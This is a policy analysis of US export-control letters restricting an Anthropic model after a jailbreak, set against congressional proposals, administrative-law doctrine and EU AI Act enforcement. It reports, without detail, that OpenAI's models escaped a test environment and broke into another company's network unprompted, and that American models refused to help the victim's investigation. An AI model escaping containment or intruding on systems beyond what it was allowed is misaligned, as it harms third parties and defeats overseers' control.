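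Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That is a reasonable general warning, since a badly designed rule can burden companies without stopping anyone dangerous, but his own prepared statement includes a counterexample, BIS's Connected Vehicles Rule. It bans software from foreign adversaries in American passenger cars from model year 2027, and connected hardware from model year 2030. Kessler told the committee that it had already made Americans safer, because several carmakers had changed their plans after discussions with BIS. The rule is public, covers a whole industry and gives companies years to prepare, and he said BIS would consider similar regimes for other sectors.

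Kessler also told the committee that he expected general rules for AI. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the June restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government. When a member asked whether the administration would set public rules and guidelines for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen." However, the general rule that BIS issued in November covers chips, and it removed the only published licence requirement for model weights.

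### The senators' letter of 3 August

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote next to six officials, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susan Wiles. By then Commerce had lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and then released it. The senators asked how the administration would treat the next model, while the House members had mostly asked what Commerce had done to Anthropic.

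After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so, the senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive". But they argued that even a justified restriction does harm if nobody can predict it, partly because customers may turn to Chinese models. They called for Congress to write a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" into law and made nine requests for the meantime (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

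One of the nine concerned a company's chance to respond. The senators asked what notice it would get, how it could submit technical evidence, how officials would protect its business secrets, how long a decision would take, and whether it could appeal. They also asked for "standards for emergency action", which implies that officials could sometimes act first and hear from the company later. Commerce could have met such a standard in June by sending the letter on Friday and giving Anthropic a written summary of the unclassified evidence the following week.

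The senators also asked for criteria that separate isolated jailbreaks, flaws that a developer can fix, and capabilities that create an unacceptable risk. Officials and Anthropic had disagreed about this distinction on 12 June. The senators wanted consistent treatment for developers with comparable capabilities, but they left it to the administration to say how to measure those capabilities.

The senators also asked how officials document their formal and informal instructions to developers to change a model, especially instructions that mention a possible export control. They cited the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents, and the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to preserve them. Officials made their first demand to Anthropic by telephone. If nobody takes notes on such a call, courts, journalists and congressional committees have no record to request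 later, and the two sides can keep disagreeing about what was said.

The senators overstated how unusual the letter was when they called the authority "infrequently used", given Commerce's record of using it in the chip trade. The June letter was new because it controlled who could use a chatbot.

They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary. None of the six officials appears to have published a reply. The White House later decided to show its testing framework only to participants, which seems, for now, to be its answer to the request for a public process.

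### Critics who want less regulation

Free-market policy analysts Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticized the June letter in a Substack post. They told readers who disliked Anthropic's approach to regulation that the intervention was still "nothing to celebrate". According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models" if the government kept using export controls without explanation. They compared the threat of another letter to a sword hanging over every laboratory.

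Chilson and Thierer share the senators' complaint about unpredictability. But the senators want Congress to write a permanent system for reviewing models, while Thierer has objected even to the administration's voluntary reviews because he thinks they amount to licensing. Anthropic is closer to the senators. It said on the day of the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". These critics could all agree that officials should give reasons, but would probably disagree about whether officials should have that power at all.

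### The complaint that Commerce does too little

Many members of Congress think Commerce is too lenient, at least with chips. At the July hearing, members of both parties criticized Kessler over gaps in enforcement, Legis1 reports. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why BIS had not acted on a letter from nine months earlier in which four committee chairmen named high-risk sectors, such as undersea cables. S&P Global reports that BIS had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the longest gap since 2008. Later in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that the agency's activities seemed to have "ground to a halt", according to the committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026).

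Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar case in a letter to Lutnick dated 15 November, though about chips reaching Chinese companies rather than the release of AI models. The committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) lists her charges, including that Commerce had let Chinese companies train models on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. She also cited reports that the department had suspended an investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials.

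Bessent had publicly supported part of her account. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, while Commerce had not. But the Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access* notes that nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules, and that the company says its business is legitimate. Lutnick's spokesperson declined to comment on the letter.

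Cantwell's and Meeks's requests were compatible, since one can want stricter controls on chips for China and still object to a worldwide restriction on one company's model. In both cases, Commerce decided largely by itself and out of public view. More interagency review might have slowed Lutnick in June, but if Bessent is right about what the other departments wanted, it might have pushed him to act in the Megaspeed case.

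BIS restricted remote access to chips on 19 November, four days after the date of Cantwell's letter. Officials could hardly have written the rule in four days, so her letter is unlikely to have caused it. The wider scandal over Megaspeed may have sped it up. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said that Congress was moving towards new restrictions.

### Bills on letters and on stopping models

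The U.S. House's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) is the bill that deals most directly with private letters. It dates from 15 April, before the dispute with Anthropic, and a committee approved it by 43 votes to 1. The bill would end an "is informed" letter after 60 days unless Commerce, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, published either the letter or a regulation setting out its terms. Commerce would also have to publish the factors officials weigh when they review applications under a presumption of denial, the standard Anthropic would have faced.

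On 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter, Michael McCaul proposed amending a larger bill to include the same provisions on letters (McCaul, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). McCaul is a Texas Republican and former chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. The House votes on an amendment like his only if its Rules Committee allows it.

The bill as drafted would leave large gaps. The 60 days run from when Commerce issues "a license or other authorization" under the letter, not from the date of the letter itself. If Commerce refused every application, a company could dispute when the period began, or whether it began at all. The sponsors probably meant to count from the letter. The bill also requires interagency review of licence applications that follow a letter, but it doesn't clearly require other departments to review the letter before Commerce sends it. Kessler could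 therefore give Congress much the same answer about procedure if the bill became law. A 60-day limit also would not have affected the June restriction, which lasted only 18 days.

Other proposals would give officials more power over models. In July, House members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order a company to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk. In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models and letting companies challenge such decisions in federal court. Congress then left for its pre-election break, and by late October the senators had not taken the proposal further, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

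In a letter of 15 October to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Anthropic proposed that officials who find a serious risk should ask a judge to block the model. The government would then have to persuade the judge before it could stop the release. Under the senators' plan, a model could stay blocked while its developer sued, a difference that matters most in the first few days.

Obernolte, who wrote the June letter to Lutnick with three others, has also introduced a bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Better public information about every developer's models might help answer Obernolte's question about comparable capabilities. He was already working on AI legislation when Lutnick sent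 his letter, so the bill is not clearly a response to it.

### What Congress can force officials to disclose

A department can ignore a letter from individual members of Congress. The letter's main effect is to put specific questions on the public record, where journalists and other members can use them. A hearing gets more information, because officials usually attend and knowingly lying to Congress about something material is a crime. That makes Kessler's testimony better evidence than the remarks of unnamed officials. But a witness can still decline to answer, as Kessler did about Jassy, or describe an evaluation without handing it over.

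Committees can subpoena documents, but the majority party normally controls that power, and in 2026 the Republicans held both chambers. If an official refuses, the committee may have to spend months in court. Congress can also attach conditions to an agency's budget. That gives it some leverage over Kessler, who wants to more than double spending on enforcement.

The export-control statute gives a few members of Congress a stronger right to information than the four House members had. Commerce must provide information it has obtained under the export regulations if the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee requests it. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) describes a letter in which Warren used this power to request, by 7 August, documents about a gap in chip controls. She and Meeks had used it together in December 2025 over plans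 to sell advanced chips to China, according to the Office of Rep. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* (2025).

Either of them could try the same with the June letter. The law covers information "obtained" under the regulations, which might include anything Amazon or Anthropic gave Commerce about the jailbreak. It less clearly covers a report written by the department's own testers. The committee would also have to keep secret anything a company had supplied in confidence, unless the full committee decided that withholding it was against the national interest. Congress could therefore learn much more than it has without the information becoming public.

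Whether a court would enforce such a request is also uncertain. In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), the D.C. Circuit allowed a group of House members to sue for information that a different statute entitled them to request. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but the members dropped their suit, and in 2023 the Court vacated the ruling without deciding whether they could sue.

Members of Congress can also seek answers through GAO, though it cannot force an agency to change course. Warren requested a GAO decision on the AI Diffusion Rule, which appears in the Senate's record for 18 May (congress.wiki, 2026). By Senate practice, putting such a decision in the record can allow a vote on rejecting a policy even if the agency never submitted it to Congress. This route probably doesn't work for the June letter, because the law exempts rules aimed at a single company. GAO could still audit how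 often BIS sends such letters and what evidence it keeps, but no member is known to have requested an audit.

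## Speed against predictability

US law did not require Commerce to write a general rule before restricting a model, because agencies have long been free to make policy one company at a time. The choice therefore mostly means weighing what attackers can do while officials draft a rule against what companies and their customers lose when nobody can predict the next notice.

### Why the law leaves the choice to agencies

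*SEC v. Chenery* (1947) concerned the managers of a utility holding company, Federal Water Service. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company, the managers bought preferred stock that would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. They committed no fraud and broke no published rule. The SEC still refused to let them convert the stock and made them give it up for what they had paid plus interest. The managers argued that the SEC could ban such trading only by a general rule for future cases.

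The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It said agencies should fill gaps in a statute with rules "as much as possible", but described three situations in which they need to decide case by case. An agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, have too little experience to turn a tentative judgment into a fixed rule, or face a problem that varies too much for a general rule to cover.

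Officials' lack of experience best explains the June letter, since they had no settled way to judge when a jailbreak was dangerous. Surprise is a weaker explanation because everyone involved expected jailbreaks of some kind, even though nobody could have predicted Amazon's particular finding. Some officials had also been considering export controls on Anthropic for weeks.

The SEC also had to explain its decision. The Court had rejected its first order against the same managers in 1943 because the precedents the SEC relied on did not support it. In 1947 the Court repeated that judges should not have to guess at an agency's reasoning, and upheld the new order partly because the SEC had explained it thoroughly. Lutnick did not give Anthropic a comparable explanation.

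Justice Robert Jackson still thought the majority was too trusting. In a dissent quoted in Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003), he mocked it for relying on the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". His criticism applies at least as well to the Commerce Department in June 2026, which had never before restricted who could use a chatbot.

In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this freedom to an agency that was changing its position. The National Labor Relations Board had decided that a company's buyers could unionise. An appeals court said the Board needed to make a rule to do this, because the decision went against its earlier ones. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that buyers' duties differed so much between companies that a general standard would have been of little use.

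The Court left some limit on this freedom by saying that the choice lies with the agency "in the first instance", so a court can still find that an agency abused its discretion. It also noted that the Board was not fining people who had relied on its earlier views. In *Ford Motor v. FTC* (1981), a federal appeals court went further and required an agency to make a rule when it was changing the law for a whole industry. Other courts have rarely followed that decision. Lutnick's view that remote use is an export would affect nearly every American cloud company, so the principle in *Ford* would favor Anthropic, but ECRA closes off the usual way of asking a court to apply it.

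The Labor Board's later history suggests that using this freedom can have drawbacks. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the Board kept deciding cases one by one while other major agencies moved towards rules. ACUS's *Facilitating the Use of Rulemaking by the NLRB* (1991) cites critics who thought this was inefficient and created harmful uncertainty. The Board eventually chose notice-and-comment rulemaking for some disputes over who belongs in a bargaining unit, because it expected long and costly litigation otherwise.

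### Kaplow on deciding before or after

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) explained when such a change is worthwhile. In his terms, officials decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. They decide what a standard requires, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, only when they apply it to what someone did. Rules typically take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use, because drivers have to guess how a court would apply them and courts have to work that out in each case. A rule therefore tends to be worth the effort when the same question comes up often.

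The June letter had features of both a rule and a standard. It named two products and required a licence for every foreign user, so for Anthropic it was as exact as any rule. OpenAI and Google learned only that Commerce might act against a model it considered too risky. They had to guess what counted as too risky, so the letter worked like a very vague standard for them.

Frontier AI only partly meets the conditions that favour a rule. Every major release raises the question of whether the model is too dangerous, but officials often can't answer it in advance, because testers may discover what a model can do, or how to get round its safeguards, only after launch. Developers also benefit from a rule only if they can easily find out what it requires. A classified threshold like the one under Executive Order 14409 removes much of that benefit.

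Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. The common objection that rules catch harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct applies mainly to simple rules. The threshold of 10^26 training operations was extremely simple. A rule based on both a model's tested cyber capabilities and the strength of its developer's safeguards could be more accurate, but officials would need to know much more to write it.

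### Wu's defence of threats

Most legal scholars regard threats as a way for agencies to avoid proper procedure. Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) argues that threats can be better than rules when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, but that they are much harder to justify in settled industries.

Wu used "threat" to mean a warning letter, speech or private meeting in which officials signal that they may act against particular conduct. He assumed the threat itself was not legally enforceable. His examples include a 2004 speech in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told internet providers to let customers use the applications they wanted. Wu feared that a rule written at such a moment would keep bad guesses in law for years, while inaction would let companies establish an industry's practices before anyone had represented the public's interests.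 Officials could make a threat quickly and retract it if it proved mistaken.

AI clearly meets Wu's condition of rapid change, but his other assumptions fit the June letter poorly. The letter was binding and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic could not ignore it and see what happened. The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 is much closer to what he defended. His worry about bad rules lasting too long also applies less to export controls than to most subjects, because BIS can publish or suspend a rule without taking comments. Still, a bad export rule can outlast its supporters, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

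### Brito's reply

Jerry Brito, then at the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, called Wu's argument dangerous in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014). He said Wu offered a false choice between making a premature rule and doing nothing, because an agency can also investigate, hold workshops or use emergency rulemaking.

Brito also denied that mistakes do less damage when officials use threats. If a threat changes what companies do, a mistaken one does harm, and mistakes are more likely in an industry that officials don't yet understand. He doubted that officials would readily withdraw threats, because they might want to protect their reputations. And he followed the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that people can plan and invest only if the government announces beforehand how it will use its power.

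His account of what followed the FCC speech is the part of the reply that helps most in judging the June letter. The commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to comply and paid $15,000, without admitting that the commission had any authority to act. Courts later found that the commission lacked the power to impose such rules. Anthropic also settled within weeks, and no court has decided whether Commerce had the power it used.

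Brito's main case study is Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, strong magnets. Some children swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages. The seller changed its labels and cooperated in a recall, but Brito says threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission eventually drove it out of business. He admits this is a single anecdote. It shows that informal pressure can destroy a company, but it is hard to tell whether a slower procedure would have done less harm overall, counting the injuries to children.

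Brito argues convincingly that agencies have alternatives to a threat, especially BIS, which can skip notice and comment without showing an emergency. He is less convincing on urgency. He compares Wu's reasoning to the "ticking bomb" argument for torture and says such emergencies almost never happen. But officials would not have time to hold a workshop if a foreign intelligence service might use a jailbreak that weekend. It is unclear how often AI models will create emergencies like this, and the public evidence does not show that there was one in June.

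His argument for leaving fast-moving industries alone also applies poorly to frontier AI. He relies on the difficulty of knowing whether a new business practice will help or hurt consumers, but a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have been a customer of the company that made the model. Competition for customers therefore gives that company little reason to prevent the attack.

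### A comparison with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, so the totals should not be used as estimates. Suppose that five developers each release two models a year and that we count the costs over two years, a period with 20 releases.

If officials choose a rule, they spend $30 million and six months drafting it. During those six months, attackers using dangerous models do $10 million of damage a month, or $60 million in all. The rule then covers the remaining 15 releases, blocking some harmless models and missing some dangerous ones. These errors cost an average of $4 million a release, or another $60 million. The total is $150 million.

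If officials choose letters, they send four, one for every five releases, and each prevents the damage immediately. A letter costs $1 million to prepare and an average of $24 million in hasty mistakes, such as shutting down a model no more dangerous than its rivals, so the four cost $100 million. Developers and customers also prepare for letters that may never come by delaying launches, hiring lawyers or paying for a second supplier. This costs $3 million per release, or $60 million across the 20 releases, which brings the total to $160 million.

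The rule is slightly cheaper, but small changes reverse the result.

| What changes | Rule ($ million) | Letters ($ million) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 160 | Rule |
| Two developers instead of five | 78 | 64 | Letters |
| Four releases a year from each developer instead of two | 270 | 320 | Rule |
| Officials have to draft the rule twice | 180 | 160 | Letters |
| Damage builds up three times as fast | 270 | 160 | Letters |
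| Damage builds up three times as fast, and attackers can switch to a rival's model | 270 | 340 | Rule |
| Mistakes of both kinds cost users twice as much | 210 | 256 | Rule |
| The rule takes one month instead of six | 117 | 160 | Rule |

The damage and the number of letters change in proportion to the number of releases. With two developers, letters are the better choice because drafting a rule still costs $30 million while almost everything else shrinks. Frequent releases favor a rule. Frontier AI has both few developers and frequent releases, so the two effects partly cancel out. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the cost of officials' time is probably tiny compared with the other costs anyway.

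The speed of harm matters more. If damage builds up three times as fast, letters are much cheaper than the rule, but only because the example assumes that a letter prevents all the damage. If attackers can switch to another developer's model, the letters no longer prevent the $180 million of damage in the first six months, and the rule is cheaper again. Officials could send letters to the other developers too, but together those letters would be close to a rule.

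A rule that takes one month costs clearly less in total than letters, and BIS can legally work that fast. But a rushed rule would probably be worse. If its mistakes cost $6 million per release instead of $4 million, the total rises to about $155 million and most of the savings over letters disappear.

### How quickly models change

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

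If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months, the time BIS took to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Over four years, the average time federal rules took in GAO's sample, it would grow about 4,000-fold. The second figure is too speculative to rely on, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks above 16 hours. A model's danger also doesn't grow in proportion to the length of tasks it can complete. But a rule that takes years to write will apply to very different models from those regulators studied while writing it.

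Over shorter periods, the same trend does little to justify private letters. Publishing a rule early the following week would have delayed the June restriction by a few days, during which this measure would grow by 2 or 3%. During a 60-day comment period it would grow by about 40%, which is substantial but might be tolerable if the danger isn't immediate. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to avoid years of drafting and to give every threshold an expiry date, but a poor reason to keep a restriction secret or limit it to one company.

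### What a letter can still stop

Fable 5 had already been public for three days when the letter arrived, so anyone who had obtained exploit code or lists of vulnerabilities from it in that time would still have them.

Even for future use, a restriction on foreigners alone would have been easy to evade. The R Street Institute points out that users register with little more than an email address and can hide their location with a virtual private network. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. R Street treats this as a reason not to use export controls on software at all. That goes too far, because officials can reduce a risk without eliminating it.

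A letter is more useful when no other available model can do the same things. Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one other available model could do the tasks in Amazon's report. Mythos's full capabilities probably did put it ahead of other models, but only briefly. Two weeks later OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready, which was reportedly comparable, so the government needed at least two developers to cooperate to keep such capabilities from becoming widely available. It had no similar power over a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

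Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, an analysis for the defence industry written three days after the letter, noted that models close to the frontier were still available from OpenAI and Google. The shutdown therefore disrupted ordinary customers less, but it was also less useful against attackers, who could switch to the same models.

The best reason for a letter in these conditions is to give defenders time to strengthen their systems, as one official suggested in June. That would be worthwhile if they could finish before rivals caught up, but the shutdown took the model away from defenders too. R Street quoted a security researcher who had seen the findings and called the shutdown an own goal for that reason.

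Speed also limits what officials can learn before they act. Forecast International cites a Politico report that officials told Amodei the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. Testers can confirm within hours that a jailbreak works, but they need longer to find out whether it gives attackers anything new, because they have to run the same tasks on other models. If the report is accurate, the government may have confirmed that the jailbreak worked without finding out whether it added to what attackers could already do.

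### Evidence on the cost of unpredictability

Some effects of the June letter are well documented, including the 18-day shutdown and the harm Legion LegalTech described in its lawsuit. But nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total loss, or of how much companies now spend guarding against another letter.

Most claims about wider effects are predictions. Chilson and Thierer expected developers to hold back new models, but the clearest documented delay is the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its wide release. OpenAI waited because officials had asked it to, which is different from a company holding back a model for fear that officials might act. Delays caused by that fear are much harder to detect, since companies rarely say when they would otherwise have launched. A delay can also have benefits if testers use the time to find something dangerous.

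The five senators who wrote on 3 August expected customers to avoid building American models into important work, and some to choose Chinese models instead. This is plausible, especially abroad. A bank in Brazil has little influence over the Commerce Department, so it may see a model it can download and run itself as safer than one Washington can switch off. R Street similarly predicts that other countries will build their own systems. Forecast International advised foreign defence companies to plan for restricted access, but also warned against exaggerating the consequences. None of the three gives figures on customers who have switched away from American models.

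The senators do give one example of a company turning to a Chinese model. According to the Office of Sen. Schiff, the company whose network OpenAI's models broke into in July used a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused to help. The immediate cause of those refusals was the models' safeguards, and the company does not seem to have been worried about a government shutdown. The senators suggest that government pressure may still have played a part, since developers who fear officials may make their models refuse too much. The classifier Anthropic added in June does block more harmless requests. But developers also have their own reasons for making models refuse requests that look like hacking.

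Their most striking claim is that after the June suspension, a Chinese laboratory on Commerce's export blacklist "saw its stock price roughly double". They do not name the company, give dates or cite a source. Even if the figure is right, the company might have released a new model or won a large contract in the same weeks, or investors might have been buying Chinese technology shares generally. Linking the rise to the letter would require comparing the share price with those of similar companies in the days after 12 June. It would also help to know whether the price fell when Lutnick lifted the restriction on 30 June.

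A rise in the share price shows only what investors expected, and they may have wrongly expected Anthropic's customers to leave. Contract cancellations, or a change after June in the proportion of business customers' requests going to Chinese models, would be much better evidence. The claim that unpredictable letters push customers towards China is reasonable, but so far it is a conjecture supported by a rise in share price that has several possible explanations.

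### Equal treatment and who benefits

R Street argues that a control based on real security concerns would also have applied to GPT-5.5, because the same technique reportedly worked on it. This is a fair criticism of the government's reasoning, but it doesn't show that officials should have left Fable 5 unrestricted. They could also have treated the companies equally by restricting both models, though customers would then have lost one of the main alternatives to Fable 5.

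Equal treatment also depends on a good measure of which models are alike. Two models may find the same bugs while one has much stronger safeguards, just as the buyers in *Bell Aerospace* had the same job title but different duties. Without such a measure, a government can treat different models alike under a uniform rule, or similar models differently through a series of letters.

A rule settles arguments between competitors about what each may do, according to a law-school casebook (H2O, *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co.*). But the same duties can burden small companies much more than large ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule requires $5 million of testing for each model. Testing one model would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion, and 10% for one that brings in $50 million. Large developers can also afford more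 lawyers to comment on a draft rule, and may support strict requirements that keep new competitors out.

Brito cites economists who found that regulation often fails to serve the general public. He uses this finding to argue against threats, but it counts against rules too. He replies that notice and comment at least limits what officials can do. BIS, however, is free to skip that process. Officials can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting less capable models, as the 10^26 threshold did in 2025.

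Letters may not be easier on small developers than general rules are. Companies that don't receive one are unaffected, but a company that does has to negotiate with officials to get it lifted. Anthropic had senior staff to send to Washington and other models to sell during the talks. A start-up with a single product and no contacts in the Commerce Department might have run out of money before officials agreed to meet it.

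## General rules that provide for company-specific orders

Lutnick's letter applied a published rule, section 744.22, but that rule barely specified what evidence officials needed, when they had to explain their decision to Anthropic or how the restriction would end. A legislature or agency can settle these questions in the general rule and still let officials act against one company within hours. The European Union has such a law for AI models, and US regulators have long used similar arrangements for aircraft and experimental drugs.

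### The EU AI Act's powers over a single model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on "providers", meaning the developers of general-purpose AI models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

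The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, list the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member states. It must give its reasons when it asks for access. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, this access may cover the weights, the source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did. In May, before adopting the regulation, the Commission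 had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its first Mythos model and still could not say whether it would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

*Article 93* contains the power closest to Lutnick's. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Oddly, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for a recall, which is much more drastic. A court might infer one, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

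The word "request" is misleading too, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### What the provider can do in reply

A provider facing a fine first gets the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them in writing. It also gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full, unredacted file if they promise not to show it to their client. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

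For other measures, the Act gives AI providers the safeguards in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, under a clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

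The July regulation adds a fast procedure that lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. The regulation doesn't set an expiry date for these measures or require that they be published, so they resemble the June letter in both respects.

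A provider could challenge this power in two ways. The Act lets the Commission write procedures for evaluations and fines, and the provider could argue that a power to block a model is more than procedure. It could also argue that there was no apparent infringement, which the Commission needs before it can use the power. A jailbreak is not in itself an infringement, so if someone got past safeguards that the provider had tested properly, the Commission might have to use its slower powers.

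The Act handles settlements better than Commerce did in June. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. The July regulation also lists the main circumstances in which the Commission can reopen a closed case, such as a broken commitment, false information or a significant change in the risk. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose his requirement without listing the circumstances in which he could do so.

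### What the Commission has done since 2 August 2026

The Commission's powers over these providers began on 2 August. It hired 38 more people for the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as a first choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

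On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the first formal requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* separates them into two sets. The first required more than 30 companies that had not yet published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and explain how they complied with copyright rules. The second went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after launch. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the recipients, so even under a general law the public may not know which companies officials have approached.

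The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission contacted both companies in October. On 6 November it sent more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that providers had filed the incident reports the Act requires but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

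On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Nothing public suggests that the Commission has yet used its new powers to compel an evaluation, restrict a model or fine anyone. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is still building secure environments where it can test models itself.

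The Commission has therefore spent four months asking questions, while Commerce went from a tip to a worldwide shutdown in about a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Commission was investigating past incidents that the companies had already contained. The Act's coverage of models still in testing is also disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission would not apply the rules to tests, but they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Companies may contest that reading in court. The scope of a general law can be as unclear as that of a letter, though here both sides at least have a text to argue about.

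Politics may also explain some of the caution. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google in July (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A recall of an American model would probably provoke him more than a fine for past conduct.

### Emergency airworthiness directives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) corrects dangerous aircraft through airworthiness directives, which are general rules about a type of aircraft or part. It normally takes comments before issuing one. When an unsafe condition needs immediate action, the FAA can send an emergency directive by fax or letter to all known owners and operators of the affected aircraft in the United States. FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that the directive binds only the people who receive it. To bind everyone else, the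 FAA must then publish an identical rule in the Federal Register.

In November 2025 an engine and the pylon holding it came off an MD-11 cargo plane during take-off. The FAA issued an emergency directive that banned MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them and made any repairs by a method the agency approved. The FAA then replaced the directive with a published rule and asked for comments. The new rule also covered other models because the agency had by then found the same unsafe condition in them, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*.

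Four House members asked Lutnick a very similar question about competing models. The FAA acted first on the aircraft that had crashed, then checked similar ones and extended the restriction. If Commerce had done the same in June, it would have had to test GPT-5.5 and either restrict it or explain why it was different.

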